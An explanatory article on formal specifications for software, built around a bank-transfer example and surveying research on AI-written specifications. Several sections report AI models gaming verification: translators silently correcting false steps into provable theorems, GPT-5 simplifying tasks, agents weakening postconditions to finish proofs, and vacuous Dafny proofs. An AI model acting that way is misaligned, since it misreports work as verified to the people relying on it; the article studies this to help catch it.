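A program that does nothing leaves 100 and 50. The total is still 150 and neither balance is negative, so versions 1 and 2 accept it. Version 1 would also accept −200 and 350. Version 2 rules out debts, but in whole units it still allows 151 different results, from 0 and 150 to 150 and 0. Version 3 allows only 70 and 80. (The next section scores all three against a set of wrong results.)

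Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes an AI-written contract for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The contract required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The contract should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

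Even version 3 doesn't mention accounts other than `src` and `dst`, so `transfer` could take 10 from account C without violating it. In a RareSkills guide to verifying blockchain tokens, the specification for creating a token states when the operation must succeed, what it changes, and that no other balance or ownership may change. The missing postcondition for `transfer` is that every balance other than those of `src` and `dst` stays the same.

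### When both accounts are the same

If A sends 30 to itself, `src` and `dst` are the same account. Version 3 then requires that account's balance to be both 100 − 30 = 70 and 100 + 30 = 130, which no program can achieve.

Certora's *ERC20 Example* contains nearly the same rule, written for a token program. The Certora Prover, a verifier for blockchain programs, reports that the rule fails when the sender and the recipient are the same. The program correctly leaves the balance unchanged in that case, so the mistake is in the specification.

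The quickest repair is to add the precondition `src != dst`, as George (2022) does in *CVL*, a set of training slides for the same verifier. A program can now satisfy the contract, but the contract allows it to do anything with a self-transfer. The faulty iToken code moved money correctly between different accounts, so it would satisfy the repaired version 3, and a proof of that would not have stopped the $8 million theft. Certora's own correction is better because it requires the exact changes when the accounts differ and an unchanged balance when they are the same.

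Another exercise from Certora shows how an added assumption can hide a bug. Players pass a ball, and player 2 must never get it. To make the proof succeed, the specification assumes that player 1 or player 3 has the ball before each pass. In a faulty version of the program, player 1 passes to player 4, who then passes to player 2. The proof still succeeds because the assumption excludes the case where player 4 has the ball, even though nobody has proved that this case can't occur.

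### Requests that the precondition leaves out

As with withdrawals, the precondition `amount <= balance[src]` leaves larger requests unspecified. If a customer asks to send 300 from A, the function could refuse, send 100, take A down to −200 or empty both accounts without violating the contract.

This can be acceptable inside a program. AdaCore's SPARK tutorial *Proof of Program Integrity* explains that a function's precondition is the caller's responsibility and that the verifier checks it at every call in the program. But no verifier checks what a customer types into a payment form, so a function that receives requests from outside the program should have a specified response to every request.

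The precondition also allows negative amounts. An amount of −30 is at most the balance, so version 3 requires the program to move 30 from B to A, leaving A with 130 and B with 20. The precondition must require the amount to be positive as well.

SPARK has a notation for splitting a contract into cases. Each case has a condition on the inputs and a required result, and the verifier checks that exactly one condition holds for every possible input. With the precondition gone, a transfer needs three cases:

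| Request | Required result | With balances of 100 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is zero, negative or more than the payer has | Refuse, and change no balance | 300 from A to B leaves 100 and 50 |
| The amount is positive and affordable, and the accounts are the same | Accept, and change no balance | 30 from A to A leaves 100 and 50 |
| The amount is positive and affordable, and the accounts differ | Accept, change each balance by exactly the amount, and change no other balance | 30 from A to B leaves 70 and 80 |

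If the second condition were only that the accounts are the same, a request to send 300 from A to A would fit two cases, and the verifier would report the overlap. It would also report a gap if no case covered amounts of zero. It can't determine whether the bank would rather allow an overdraft than refuse the transfer. A team without a verifier can get part of the benefit of these checks from a decision table, which the engineering guide *Specification* recommends. The table has a row for every combination of yes-or-no conditions, so three conditions need eight rows, and a missing row is easy to see.

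### A simple program as the specification

A team can also specify `transfer` by writing a second function that does the same job in the simplest possible way:

```
def model_transfer(balance, src, dst, amount):
    if not 0 < amount <= balance[src]:
        return "refused"
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount
    return "accepted"
```

This is a reference model, a simple program whose answers the real system must match. It rejects a transfer of 300. When an account holding 100 transfers 30 to itself, the model subtracts 30, reads the balance again and adds 30 to the remaining 70, so the account ends with 100. The real system may spread its accounts over many databases and servers, but the model ignores this. A test sends the same random requests to both and compares their replies and balances after each one. A system that does nothing fails at the first transfer the model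 accepts.

Amazon used this method on ShardStore, a program that stores customers' data on disk for its S3 cloud service. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports that ShardStore had about 44,000 lines of code, while its reference models had 450. ShardStore finds data through a log-structured merge tree, a complicated structure designed for fast writing to disk. The model of that component is an ordinary hash table in memory.

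The test generated random sequences of operations and applied each operation to both programs. The operations included storing data, reading data, rebooting, and running the background task that reclaims disk space. The last two do nothing in the model, so if either changed what the real program returned, it had corrupted something.

Purely random keys would have made a poor test because two of them rarely coincide, so almost every read would have looked up data that the test had never stored. Bornholt and colleagues therefore made the generator favour keys it had already used, without excluding others. They also tried imitating the pattern of real customer traffic, but this made no difference. When a test failed, the tool automatically shortened the sequence of operations. In one case it cut 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations with one crash.

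Requiring the real program to give the same answers as the model is too strict after a failure, because a crash may legitimately lose data that hasn't reached the disk. The team extended the model to define which data a crash may lose. After a simulated disk error, the program was allowed to return no data, but never the wrong data.

These checks, together with separate tests of concurrent operations, kept 16 bugs from reaching production. Two were in the reference models, so even 450 lines of deliberately simple specification contained mistakes. The checks also missed a bug that someone later found in code review. Every test had used a cache so large that the faulty code, which handled cache misses, hardly ever ran. The team didn't test what happens when the disk fills up, because the model offered no simple way to distinguish a leak from the space the program legitimately needs.

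An older program can serve as the reference model for its replacement. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon spent four years building a new engine in Dafny to decide who may access what in its cloud. The engine runs a billion times a second, and the new version had to behave the same as the old one. This is sensible when customers depend on the current behaviour, but it makes any mistake in the old engine part of the specification. The developers of Quint, a language for executable specifications, also compared a model with real code during an AI-assisted change to Malachite, a program that lets many computers agree on a shared record.

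### State models for transfers that overlap

A contract describes one call at a time, but calls that are each correct can together produce a wrong result. Milo and colleagues give the example of Dexter, a currency exchange on a blockchain. An early version had already been formally verified for functional correctness. But a user who traded 14 tokens and then 16 received 10 units of currency in total, while trading all 30 at once would have yielded only 9. The second trade began before the payment for the first had left the exchange, so the program calculated the price from an outdated reserve. The developers fixed this before the exchange opened.

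A state model also covers what happens in the middle of a call. Here is one for a transfer of 30, in the style of TLA+:

```
Init     == a = 100 /\ b = 50 /\ step = "start"

Withdraw == step = "start"     /\ a' = a - 30 /\ b' = b
                               /\ step' = "withdrawn"
Deposit  == step = "withdrawn" /\ a' = a      /\ b' = b + 30
                               /\ step' = "done"

NoOverdraft    == a >= 0 /\ b >= 0
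TotalUnchanged == a + b = 150
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and `a'` is the value of `a` after the step. The last two lines are proposed invariants. The model can reach three states:

| State | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| withdrawn | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| done | 70 | 80 | 150 |

(A University of Tartu exercise gets the same count for a single transfer.) `NoOverdraft` holds in all three states. `TotalUnchanged` fails in the middle one, when the 30 has left A but hasn't reached B. The first version of the contract didn't have this problem because a postcondition applies only at the end of a call. The team can add a variable for money in transit and require that amount and the two balances to sum to 150. Or it can make the withdrawal and deposit a single step, as *Specification* does in a model with the same balances. The model then assumes that nothing else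 in the bank can observe or interrupt a half-finished transfer, and the real database must guarantee this.

Learn TLA+'s *Conceptual Overview* explains a classic fault caused by overlapping operations, which can also occur with the balances used here. Suppose A's owner sends B two payments at once, of 30 and 80. Each payment takes three steps: check the balance, withdraw, deposit.

| What happens | A | B |
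|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 |
| The first payment checks that 30 is at most 100 | 100 | 50 |
| The second payment checks that 80 is at most 100 | 100 | 50 |
| The first payment withdraws 30 | 70 | 50 |
| The second payment withdraws 80 | −10 | 50 |

Both checks were correct when they ran. If each state includes how far each payment has got, this model has 20 reachable states, and A is overdrawn in four. A test may never hit a bad order, but a model checker explores every order and prints a sequence of steps like the one above. If checking and withdrawing become a single step, the model has only nine reachable states, and A is overdrawn in none. Learn TLA+ points out that without this kind of exploration, a programmer who adds a lock can't tell whether it has removed the fault or only made it rarer.

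The checker can explore only a limited model. The one in Learn TLA+ has two people, each with a starting balance from 1 to 10, and two transfers, which gives 100 starting points. The checker would miss a fault that appears only with more accounts or transfers, though Learn TLA+ argues from experience that most errors show up in very small models. A correct model also doesn't guarantee correct code, because programmers may not have built what the model describes. For ShardStore, Bornholt and colleagues ran the real code with events in different orders, covering every order for small critical pieces and random orders for larger tests.

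### Requiring the system to act

A bank that never transfers any money satisfies `NoOverdraft`, just as a system that refuses everybody satisfies a rule against unauthorized access. So the specification must also require the system to accept valid requests.

Even a rule that requires exact changes can have this gap. A blockchain program refuses a call by reverting, which means it stops and undoes any changes. George explains in his slides that the Certora Prover ignores such calls by default, so a program that refuses every transfer satisfies the rule that a transfer must move exactly the requested amount. George therefore adds a rule that a transfer must revert when the balance is too small and another that it must not revert otherwise.

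The second of these rules was harder to write and ended up with five exceptions. A transfer may also revert if the caller attached a payment, if the recipient's balance would exceed the largest number the program can store, or if either the sender or the recipient is the blank address zero. These are legitimate reasons to refuse a transfer, but they are easy to miss in a first draft. The finished rules cover balances below and above the transfer amount but not equal to it, so a program could refuse to transfer a customer's entire balance without breaking either rule.

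Bornholt and colleagues specified ShardStore's crash behavior with a prohibition and a requirement to act. ShardStore must not lose data in a crash once it has reported that data as saved. A program that never reports anything as saved would satisfy this rule, so they also required every operation to be reported as saved after a normal shutdown.

Milo and colleagues found new bugs by writing requirements of this kind for the program behind a public sale of tokens by the browser company Brave. They required that it always be possible for the sale to succeed if buyers have enough money, and that it always be possible to withdraw all the money the program holds. The program met neither requirement, despite several earlier audits.

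In a state model, the requirement is that something eventually happens. In TLA+, the requirement for the single transfer above is `<>(step = "done")`, where `<>` means "eventually". The model must also assume fairness, meaning that a step that stays possible will eventually occur. Without this assumption, the model allows the system to stop halfway, with the 30 in neither account.

All of these methods require someone to describe the valid requests. For a transfer, one line is enough (the amount is positive and the payer has enough money), and a property-based test can generate such requests and check that the function accepts them. Describing valid requests is harder when software has to interpret what people ask for. In a *New Post* newsletter on verifying web applications, fernanda argues that tests can't sample enough of the possible requests, and proposes writing a formal condition for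 which interpretations preserve the user's intent. To write that condition for a banking assistant, someone still has to decide whether sending last month's amount is an acceptable interpretation of "pay my rent".

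## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A verifier checks a program against its specification. It has no access to what a customer meant by "pay my rent", so a specification that gets the request wrong can pass as easily as a correct one. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests a checking tool partly on 182 Dafny contracts that don't match their English requirements, even though Dafny verifies the code in every case.

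Faithfulness is how closely a specification matches the intent it was written from. Checking faithfulness requires information not available to the verifier, such as a result known to be right or an answer from the person who made the request. There are several ways to check, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort.

### Known right and wrong results

In the transfer example, A holds 100, B holds 50 and a customer sends 30 from A to B, so the right result is 70 and 80. A team can score the three versions of the contract by making up some wrong results and seeing which ones each version rejects:

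| A and B afterwards | What went wrong | Version 1 (total unchanged) | Version 2 (also no negative balance) | Version 3 (also exact changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | Nothing moved | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 70 and 50 | The money left A and never arrived | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 100 and 80 | B received money that A never paid | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 80 and 70 | Only 20 moved | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
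| 160 and −10 | 60 moved the wrong way | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wrong results rejected | | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All three versions also accept 70 and 80. The team has to check this too, because a contract that rejects everything would score five out of five.

Version 3 still doesn't protect account C, and the table doesn't show this because no row includes C. Whoever forgot C when writing the contract will probably forget it again when listing wrong results, so someone else should write the list.

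Preconditions need the same treatment. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, sort test cases into four groups, and the transfer contract has had a fault in each:

- Valid inputs, which the precondition should accept. The repair `src != dst` turns away a customer who sends 30 from A to A.
- Invalid inputs, which it should reject. The original precondition, `amount <= balance[src]`, accepts an amount of −30.
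- Right results, which the postcondition should accept. Version 3 rejects the right result of a self-transfer, an unchanged balance of 100.
- Wrong results, which it should reject. Versions 1 and 2 accept some of those in the table.

Testing only the postcondition can make a useless specification look correct. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every right result and rejected every wrong one in its tests, but its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle. Any program meets such a specification, because it never applies. They constructed the example to show that these tests can miss this mistake, so it isn't evidence of how often models make it.

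Many specifications don't run, which makes them hard to test. Agarwal and colleagues worked around this by extending a Verus feature that compiles specifications into ordinary Rust functions. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give each Lean postcondition an executable version and prove that the two agree on all valid inputs. A team can then test the executable version and use the original in proofs. This provides much of what both sides wanted in the old dispute over executable specifications.

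Proving that the twins agree can expose mistakes that tests and review miss. Wang and colleagues had AI models write specifications for 3,037 programming exercises, and all the specifications passed their tests and a review by other models. Attempts to prove the twins equal then exposed mistakes in 31 specifications. In 19 of those, the mistake was in the original postcondition, which the tests never run.

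Examples can also catch mistakes before the specification is finished. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model write a specification from the top down, one definition at a time, and checks each new definition against the user's examples. One task is to choose where to place a bomb that destroys every wall in its row and column. In the user's example, the grid has one cell and the answer is row 1, column 1. Suppose the model writes a definition that counts rows and columns from 0, so that the only valid position is row 0, column 0. The tool treats the unwritten definitions as unknowns and uses a solver to check whether any choice of them could make the specification accept the example's answer. None could, so the model has to correct its definition before it writes the rest.

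That example works because it lies at the edge of the grid. An answer of row 2, column 2 in a three-by-three grid would be valid under either way of counting, so this check would pass. For transfers, edge examples include an amount of zero, the payer's whole balance, and one unit more than that balance.

### Deliberately broken programs

People tend to think of the same few wrong results. A tool can produce more by making mutants of a correct program and running them. Deleting the deposit from `transfer` leaves balances of 70 and 50, and deleting the withdrawal leaves 100 and 80. Versions 1 and 2 reject both results, so these mutants don't show how the versions differ. Showing the difference requires a fault that makes a balance negative.

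*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses mutants to grade assertions that language models inserted into correct programs. It keeps only mutants that pass at least one test and fail at least one, because a mutant that passes every test may not be faulty, and one that fails every test is too easy to catch.

The largest model tested without extra training, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.90 for writing assertions that run, 0.63 for assertions that hold in the correct program, and only 0.26 for rejecting mutants. One example in the paper is a program that merges overlapping time intervals. Asserting that the list of intervals has a length of at least zero would be useless, because that is true of every list. Asserting that no intervals overlap before the merge would be too strong, because the program exists to handle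 overlaps. Training on assertions that had passed checks against both the correct program and mutants more than quadrupled one model's score for rejecting mutants. These are small, older models, and current ones would probably score much higher without extra training.

A related check is to look for a trivial program that satisfies the specification, such as the sorting function that always returns an empty list or the transfer that does nothing. Amster and colleagues mention a system, AlphaVerus, that has a model attempt this, and a person can do it in a few minutes.

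*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the verifier to rule out every wrong result at once. An ordinary proof shows that whatever the program returns satisfies the specification. *VeriEquivBench* also requires a proof of the converse, that whatever satisfies the specification is what the program returns. Suppose a function returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. The verifier would have to prove that every number that is at least a equals the function's result. This is false when a = 1 and b = 5, because 3 satisfies the postcondition but the function returns 5, so the postcondition is too weak.

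An earlier analysis had found errors in 10 percent of a set of 50 verified Dafny programs written by experts, and the new check found problems in nine more. One of them swaps the first and last elements of an array, but its postcondition doesn't require the array to keep its length.

The method wrongly rejects specifications that deliberately leave a choice open, such as one that lets a search return any position where the item occurs. It also accepts a program and specification that are wrong in the same way. Zeng and colleagues found that when GPT-5 produced a matching pair, it had often simplified the task instead of doing what the user asked. Testing with mutants has a similar limit, because the tool makes them from a program that somebody believes is correct. If that program is based on a misreading of the request, a specification based on the same misreading will get an excellent score.

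### Assumptions that can never hold

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave AI models steps of mathematical reasoning to translate into Lean, some with deliberate mistakes. One step starts from 3^x = 5 and concludes that 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x, so a faithful translation would be a false theorem that nobody could prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, show what Kimina, a model trained for such translations, wrote:

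```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. The assumption `h` can therefore never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 51. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning valid but not useful. When the step had the right value, 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

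The simplest test for this fault is to find one case that satisfies all the assumptions together. For the transfer contract, balances of 100 and 50 and an amount of 30 will do. The team can also add a false statement and see whether the verifier proves it from the assumptions:

```
assume 0 < amount <= balance[src]
assert false
```

If the verifier can prove `false` from the assumptions, they contradict each other. If it can't, it may have failed to find a contradiction that exists, so a concrete case that satisfies all the assumptions is better evidence that they are consistent.

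A postcondition can also be impossible to satisfy, as version 3 is for self-transfers. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found a common cause in human-written Lean specifications. In 15 of them, the writer had used "and" where the meaning required "if … then". For example, "if the payer can afford the amount, the balances change" might become "the payer can afford the amount and the balances change", which no program can satisfy when the payer can't afford it.

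These tests miss assumptions that can hold but exclude the case that matters. `src != dst` can hold, and so can the assumption in Certora's ball game that player 1 or player 3 has the ball. The tests also miss a translation that corrects a mistake in the original. If Kimina had changed 51 to 45 and made x a real number, the theorem would have been true and its assumption could have held, but the theorem would not have been a translation of the step.

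Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when translation turns a false reasoning step into a provable statement. To measure it, they took 12,784 correct steps and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and a separate AI prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If the prover proved the translation of a changed step, that counted as a silent correction, though roughly 2 percent of the changed steps may still have been true.

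All four models trained specifically for translation often corrected false steps. Goedel, the best of them on correct steps, did so most often on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. The researchers suspect that training that rewards provable output teaches a model to produce something provable whatever the input. Anyone who uses a model to write specifications has the same reason to worry, because a specification that the code can easily meet looks like success.

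The measurement catches only mistakes that change whether a statement is true. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every true step and 0 = 1 for every false one would get a perfect score. A team can still use the idea by asking its model to translate a requirement that the existing program certainly breaks, such as a fee of 1 on every transfer. If the program verifies against the resulting specification, the specification does not express the fee requirement.

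### Translation back into plain language

Few people at a bank can read a formal contract, but most can read a plain English translation of it. Version 2 translates roughly to "After a transfer, the two balances add up to what they did before, and neither is below zero." A reader who knows nothing about programming may notice that the translation leaves out the amount transferred.

Whoever describes the contract in English has to do so without knowing what it was supposed to mean. A model that has just read "sort a list" may describe the contract as guaranteeing a sorted list even if it guarantees less. The claimcheck tool therefore uses two separate model calls. The first gets only the contract and describes it in English. The second compares that description with the original requirement and judges whether they express the same guarantee.

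In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The contract had the right form but one wrong index, and the first model described it as returning "all elements except the last one". The error was then easy for the second model to detect, because the difference between first and last is obvious in English.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. The Dafny pairs were contracts for textbook programs, and the rest were competition mathematics in Lean, Isabelle (another proof assistant) and Rocq. In some pairs the two sides matched, and in others one side had a deliberate defect. About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so that a judge couldn't do well just by spotting edits. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs the judge accepts and the share of defective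 pairs it catches, so guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the requirement with the formal statement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Translation back, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the defects when the first model was given the requirement, so withholding it helped. But most of the tool's advantage over the second method comes from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean, the tool missed about 12 percent of the defective statements, while the single model with the list missed about 4 percent. For someone about to rely on a proof, a missed defect is usually worse than a false alarm, so using both methods may be wiser than replacing one with the other.

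The advantage also depends on the judge. A stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91 and 95 percent by comparing the two sides directly, and a variant of the tool gained almost nothing over the same model with the list. In an earlier experiment that Amster and colleagues cite, on Lean statements written by models and labelled by hand, translation back did clearly worse than direct comparison. The defects that Amster and colleagues used in their own work were also artificial and often easy, and in Isabelle 92 percent of the defective statements simply negated the right one. Translation back seems most useful with a weaker judge, or when a person will read the English.

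### Model judges

A model's approval is weak evidence that a specification matches its requirement, though many teams will start by asking a model directly because this is easy to set up. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge 191 wrong specifications that it had written, each of which had failed at least one test. It approved 49 of them, about a quarter. Judging its own work may have made the model more lenient, but the same applies to a team that uses one model to both write and check its specifications.

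Judges also reject faithful specifications. The single model in the first row of the table above rejected 20 percent of the faithful Dafny contracts. It also missed a quarter of the mismatches in which the defect was in the English.

A judge can catch a missing requirement that nobody wrote a test for. It works best as a source of objections, and each objection should include a concrete input and result that the specification treats wrongly, so the team can run the example. The team still needs the other checks even if the judge approves the specification.

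### How well models write specifications

Verus-SpecGym contains 581 tasks from the programming contest site Codeforces. In each task, the model reads an English problem statement and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. While it works, it can run three sample cases, all of which the specification should accept. The final evaluation uses more than 200 cases per task on average, drawn from all four groups above. Many come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. A specification counts as correct only if it gets every case right.

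Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three open models succeeded on between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. GPT-5.3 Codex often wrote specifications that allowed too much. Its specifications accepted everything they should have on 76.6 percent of the tasks, but they also rejected everything they should have on only 57.8 percent.

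A model can understand a problem and still write a wrong specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks that had a single right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. A model's success at coding a task is therefore poor evidence that its specification of the same task is right.

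Wang and colleagues tested how well models write specifications for 300 LeetCode exercises, which are typical of programming job interviews. A specification had to compile in Lean, pass its tests and satisfy several model judges. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at the first attempt on 57.7 percent of the exercises. A much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained using the test results as a reward, reached 65.7 percent. Experts then reviewed 100 accepted specifications and found 10 wrong, all in the precondition, which defines the valid inputs. So these percentages are probably a little too high, and preconditions again proved easy to get wrong.

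Sosso and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the exercises in *CLEVER* (2025), a collection of 161 short programming problems. The model's success rate was 41.6 percent under the collection's own rules, which count a specification only if the model proves it equivalent to a hidden reference that a person wrote.

| Tested by | Model | What counted as success | Rate |
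|---|---|---|---|
| Sosso and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude judged it a defensible reading, in any of up to three runs | 98.8% |
| Sosso and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Proved equivalent to the reference, in any of up to three runs | 41.6% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Every hidden test, one run | 51.1% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Every hidden test, one run | 77.8% |
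| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Tests and model judges, one attempt | 57.7% |

The 41.6 percent figure understates Claude's ability because many of the references were wrong. *VERINA* (2025), which presents a rival collection, had already pointed out that this kind of scoring requires a sound and complete reference. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 references. For another 13 exercises, the description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. Claude proved equivalence for 81.3 percent of the 80 exercises whose references were sound.

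The 98.8 percent figure is generous. It counts an exercise as a success if any of up to three runs succeeded, and the first run alone gives 91.3 percent. In the later runs, Claude had examples, test cases, and guidelines based on its mistakes in the first. Most importantly, Claude itself decided whether its specifications were defensible. The researchers inspected its arguments and found them reliable, and Claude had to attempt a proof of equivalence each time, which tends to reveal differences. Its verdict is therefore better evidence than a simple yes from a judge, but weaker evidence than passing hidden tests.

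The same model scored only 51.1 percent on Verus-SpecGym, apparently mainly because its tasks are harder. Contest problems have longer descriptions and many input conditions, and one wrong answer on any hidden case means failure. Agarwal and colleagues also limited each task to $2.50 of computing, which an expensive model may use up sooner. Results vary even between similar collections, since Claude Opus 5 scored 77.8 percent at the first attempt on VERINA.

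A strong model will probably write a defensible specification for most short functions with clear descriptions, and probably often make a mistake in a longer specification. Newer models are likely to do better. A bank can't tell from published rates how well a model will specify the bank's own rules, so it should try the model on some rules for which it already has trusted test cases.

### Human review

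Reading formal specifications is slow, and experts aren't especially good at it. People wrote the 80 faulty references in CLEVER, and in 48 of them the writer mistranslated the idea into Lean, for example by using "and" instead of "if … then", or by applying an operator to more or less of the formula than intended. Verification didn't reliably expose these faults. For 34 exercises with a faulty reference, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the reference.

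Claude's own faulty specifications, by contrast, contained few slips of notation and mostly left out a requirement. This suggests that tools should look for slips of notation while people concentrate on what is missing. A reviewer can do that without reading Lean, by taking each sentence of the English requirement and asking for an example of a wrong result that the specification rejects because of that sentence.

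Some errors survive every automatic check. When people reviewed Wang and colleagues' 300 exercises, they found nine in which the postcondition and its runnable version reflected the same misunderstanding of the problem. All nine had passed the tests and the model judges, and the proofs that the two versions agreed were valid.

Other questions have no right or wrong answer until somebody makes a decision. The bank could refuse a transfer of zero or accept it and change nothing. Both are sensible, and a contract for either can pass every check in this section. Most of the differences between Claude's defensible readings and the CLEVER references were of this sort, and the largest group concerned inputs at the edge of what the program must handle. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all the admissible readings of 105 exercises. It produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched the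 reference. Nobody can tell from a longer list of readings which one the author had in mind, but the list is a good source of questions to ask.

This is why the people who know what was meant should make the final decision, even though they make mistakes when they read or write formulas. A tool can show them that two readings differ for a transfer of zero, and they can say which they want. They should see the cases on which the candidate specifications disagree, along with the plain-language version. Zeng and colleagues' method ends with the user confirming a translation of the specification, but a Claude model took the user's place in their experiments, so the results don't show how well real users would do this.

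The audit of CLEVER came closer to checking the references against their intended meaning, because Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to the collection's creators, who knew that meaning best. The creators had published the references as correct, but they agreed with all 80 findings when they saw the specific faults.

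## Checking the software against the specification

An AI agent seldom gets a program right the first time, so it works in a loop. It writes the code, runs the tests or the verifier, reads the failure, repairs the code and runs the check again. Suppose the agent's first draft of `transfer` reads both balances before changing either, as iToken's code did. A test that sends 30 from A to B passes, but one that sends 30 from A to A fails with a message that the balance should be 100 but is 130. The agent can work out from those two numbers that the deposit started from an outdated balance. It moves the second read to after the withdrawal and reruns all the tests, since the repair may have broken something else.

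DoltHub (2025), a database company, describes the same routine with a compilation step before the tests. After every repair, the agent recompiles the program and fixes any compiler errors before running the tests again. It can repeat this loop hundreds of times without involving the user.

A failed proof is harder to act on than a failed test. The test gives the agent an input and a wrong result, but a verifier may report only that it couldn't prove a postcondition. The code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or both may be right and the proof needs an extra hint. The agent can clear the error by correcting the code or supplying the hint, but it can also do so by weakening the postcondition. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing the proof has an incentive to weaken it.

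The loop can work well when the specification stays fixed. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how AI agents sped up the verified zlib library. They repeatedly rewrote parts of it, and a change counted only if the round-trip theorem still had a valid proof. In one benchmark the library compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, though other libraries were still faster and it used more memory. The agents needed both the proof, to check that their changes didn't lose data, and timing tests, to check that the changes made the library faster.

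Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, write the loop's stopping rule as E(P, R, M) = pass, where P is the program, R the written requirements, M the assumed conditions of use, and E the test suite or verifier. The agent changes only P while the loop runs. If E is a sound proof, P can't violate R under the conditions M. But R may require very little, the program that runs may differ from the one in the proof, and the agent may find a program that passes the check without doing what anyone wanted.

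### When the specification requires nothing

Consider a function that should return the largest number in a list. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use it to show two ways in which Dafny can accept worthless code. In one, the specification file defines a correct condition called `MaxCorrect`, but the function has no postcondition and never mentions it. Dafny checks a few general matters, such as whether the function terminates, and accepts whatever it returns. In the other, the function does promise `MaxCorrect`, but the condition is too weak. It looks roughly like this:

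```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For [5, 3, 7] this returns 0, and the proof is valid. A useful condition would require that the result is in the list and that no element is larger than it.

Vempaty and colleagues grade verified programs at three levels. At level 1, the verifier accepts the program. At level 2, the program also has at least one postcondition. At level 3, at least one postcondition refers to something that the separate specification file defines, which ties the proof to the specification. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for three collections of short exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise:

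| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the verifier accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Level 3: share of accepted programs tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Claude was following the example in its prompt when it left out postconditions. Vempaty and colleagues were reproducing a method from 2025 and copied its example word for word. That example contains a function without a postcondition and a main program with some expected results. Dafny assumes the expected results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The programs themselves were mostly fine, and 92.6 percent of the attempts at HumanEval passed its ordinary tests. But it would be a mistake to report 99.1 percent as the share of programs proved correct.

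The 1.9 percent should also be read with caution, because the level 3 check only looks for names from the specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds and does not analyze what a condition means. It rejects `ensures r == 2 * x`, a good postcondition for a function that doubles a number, because nothing in it comes from that file, yet it accepts the useless `MaxCorrect` above. The more informative figure for HumanEval is that 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

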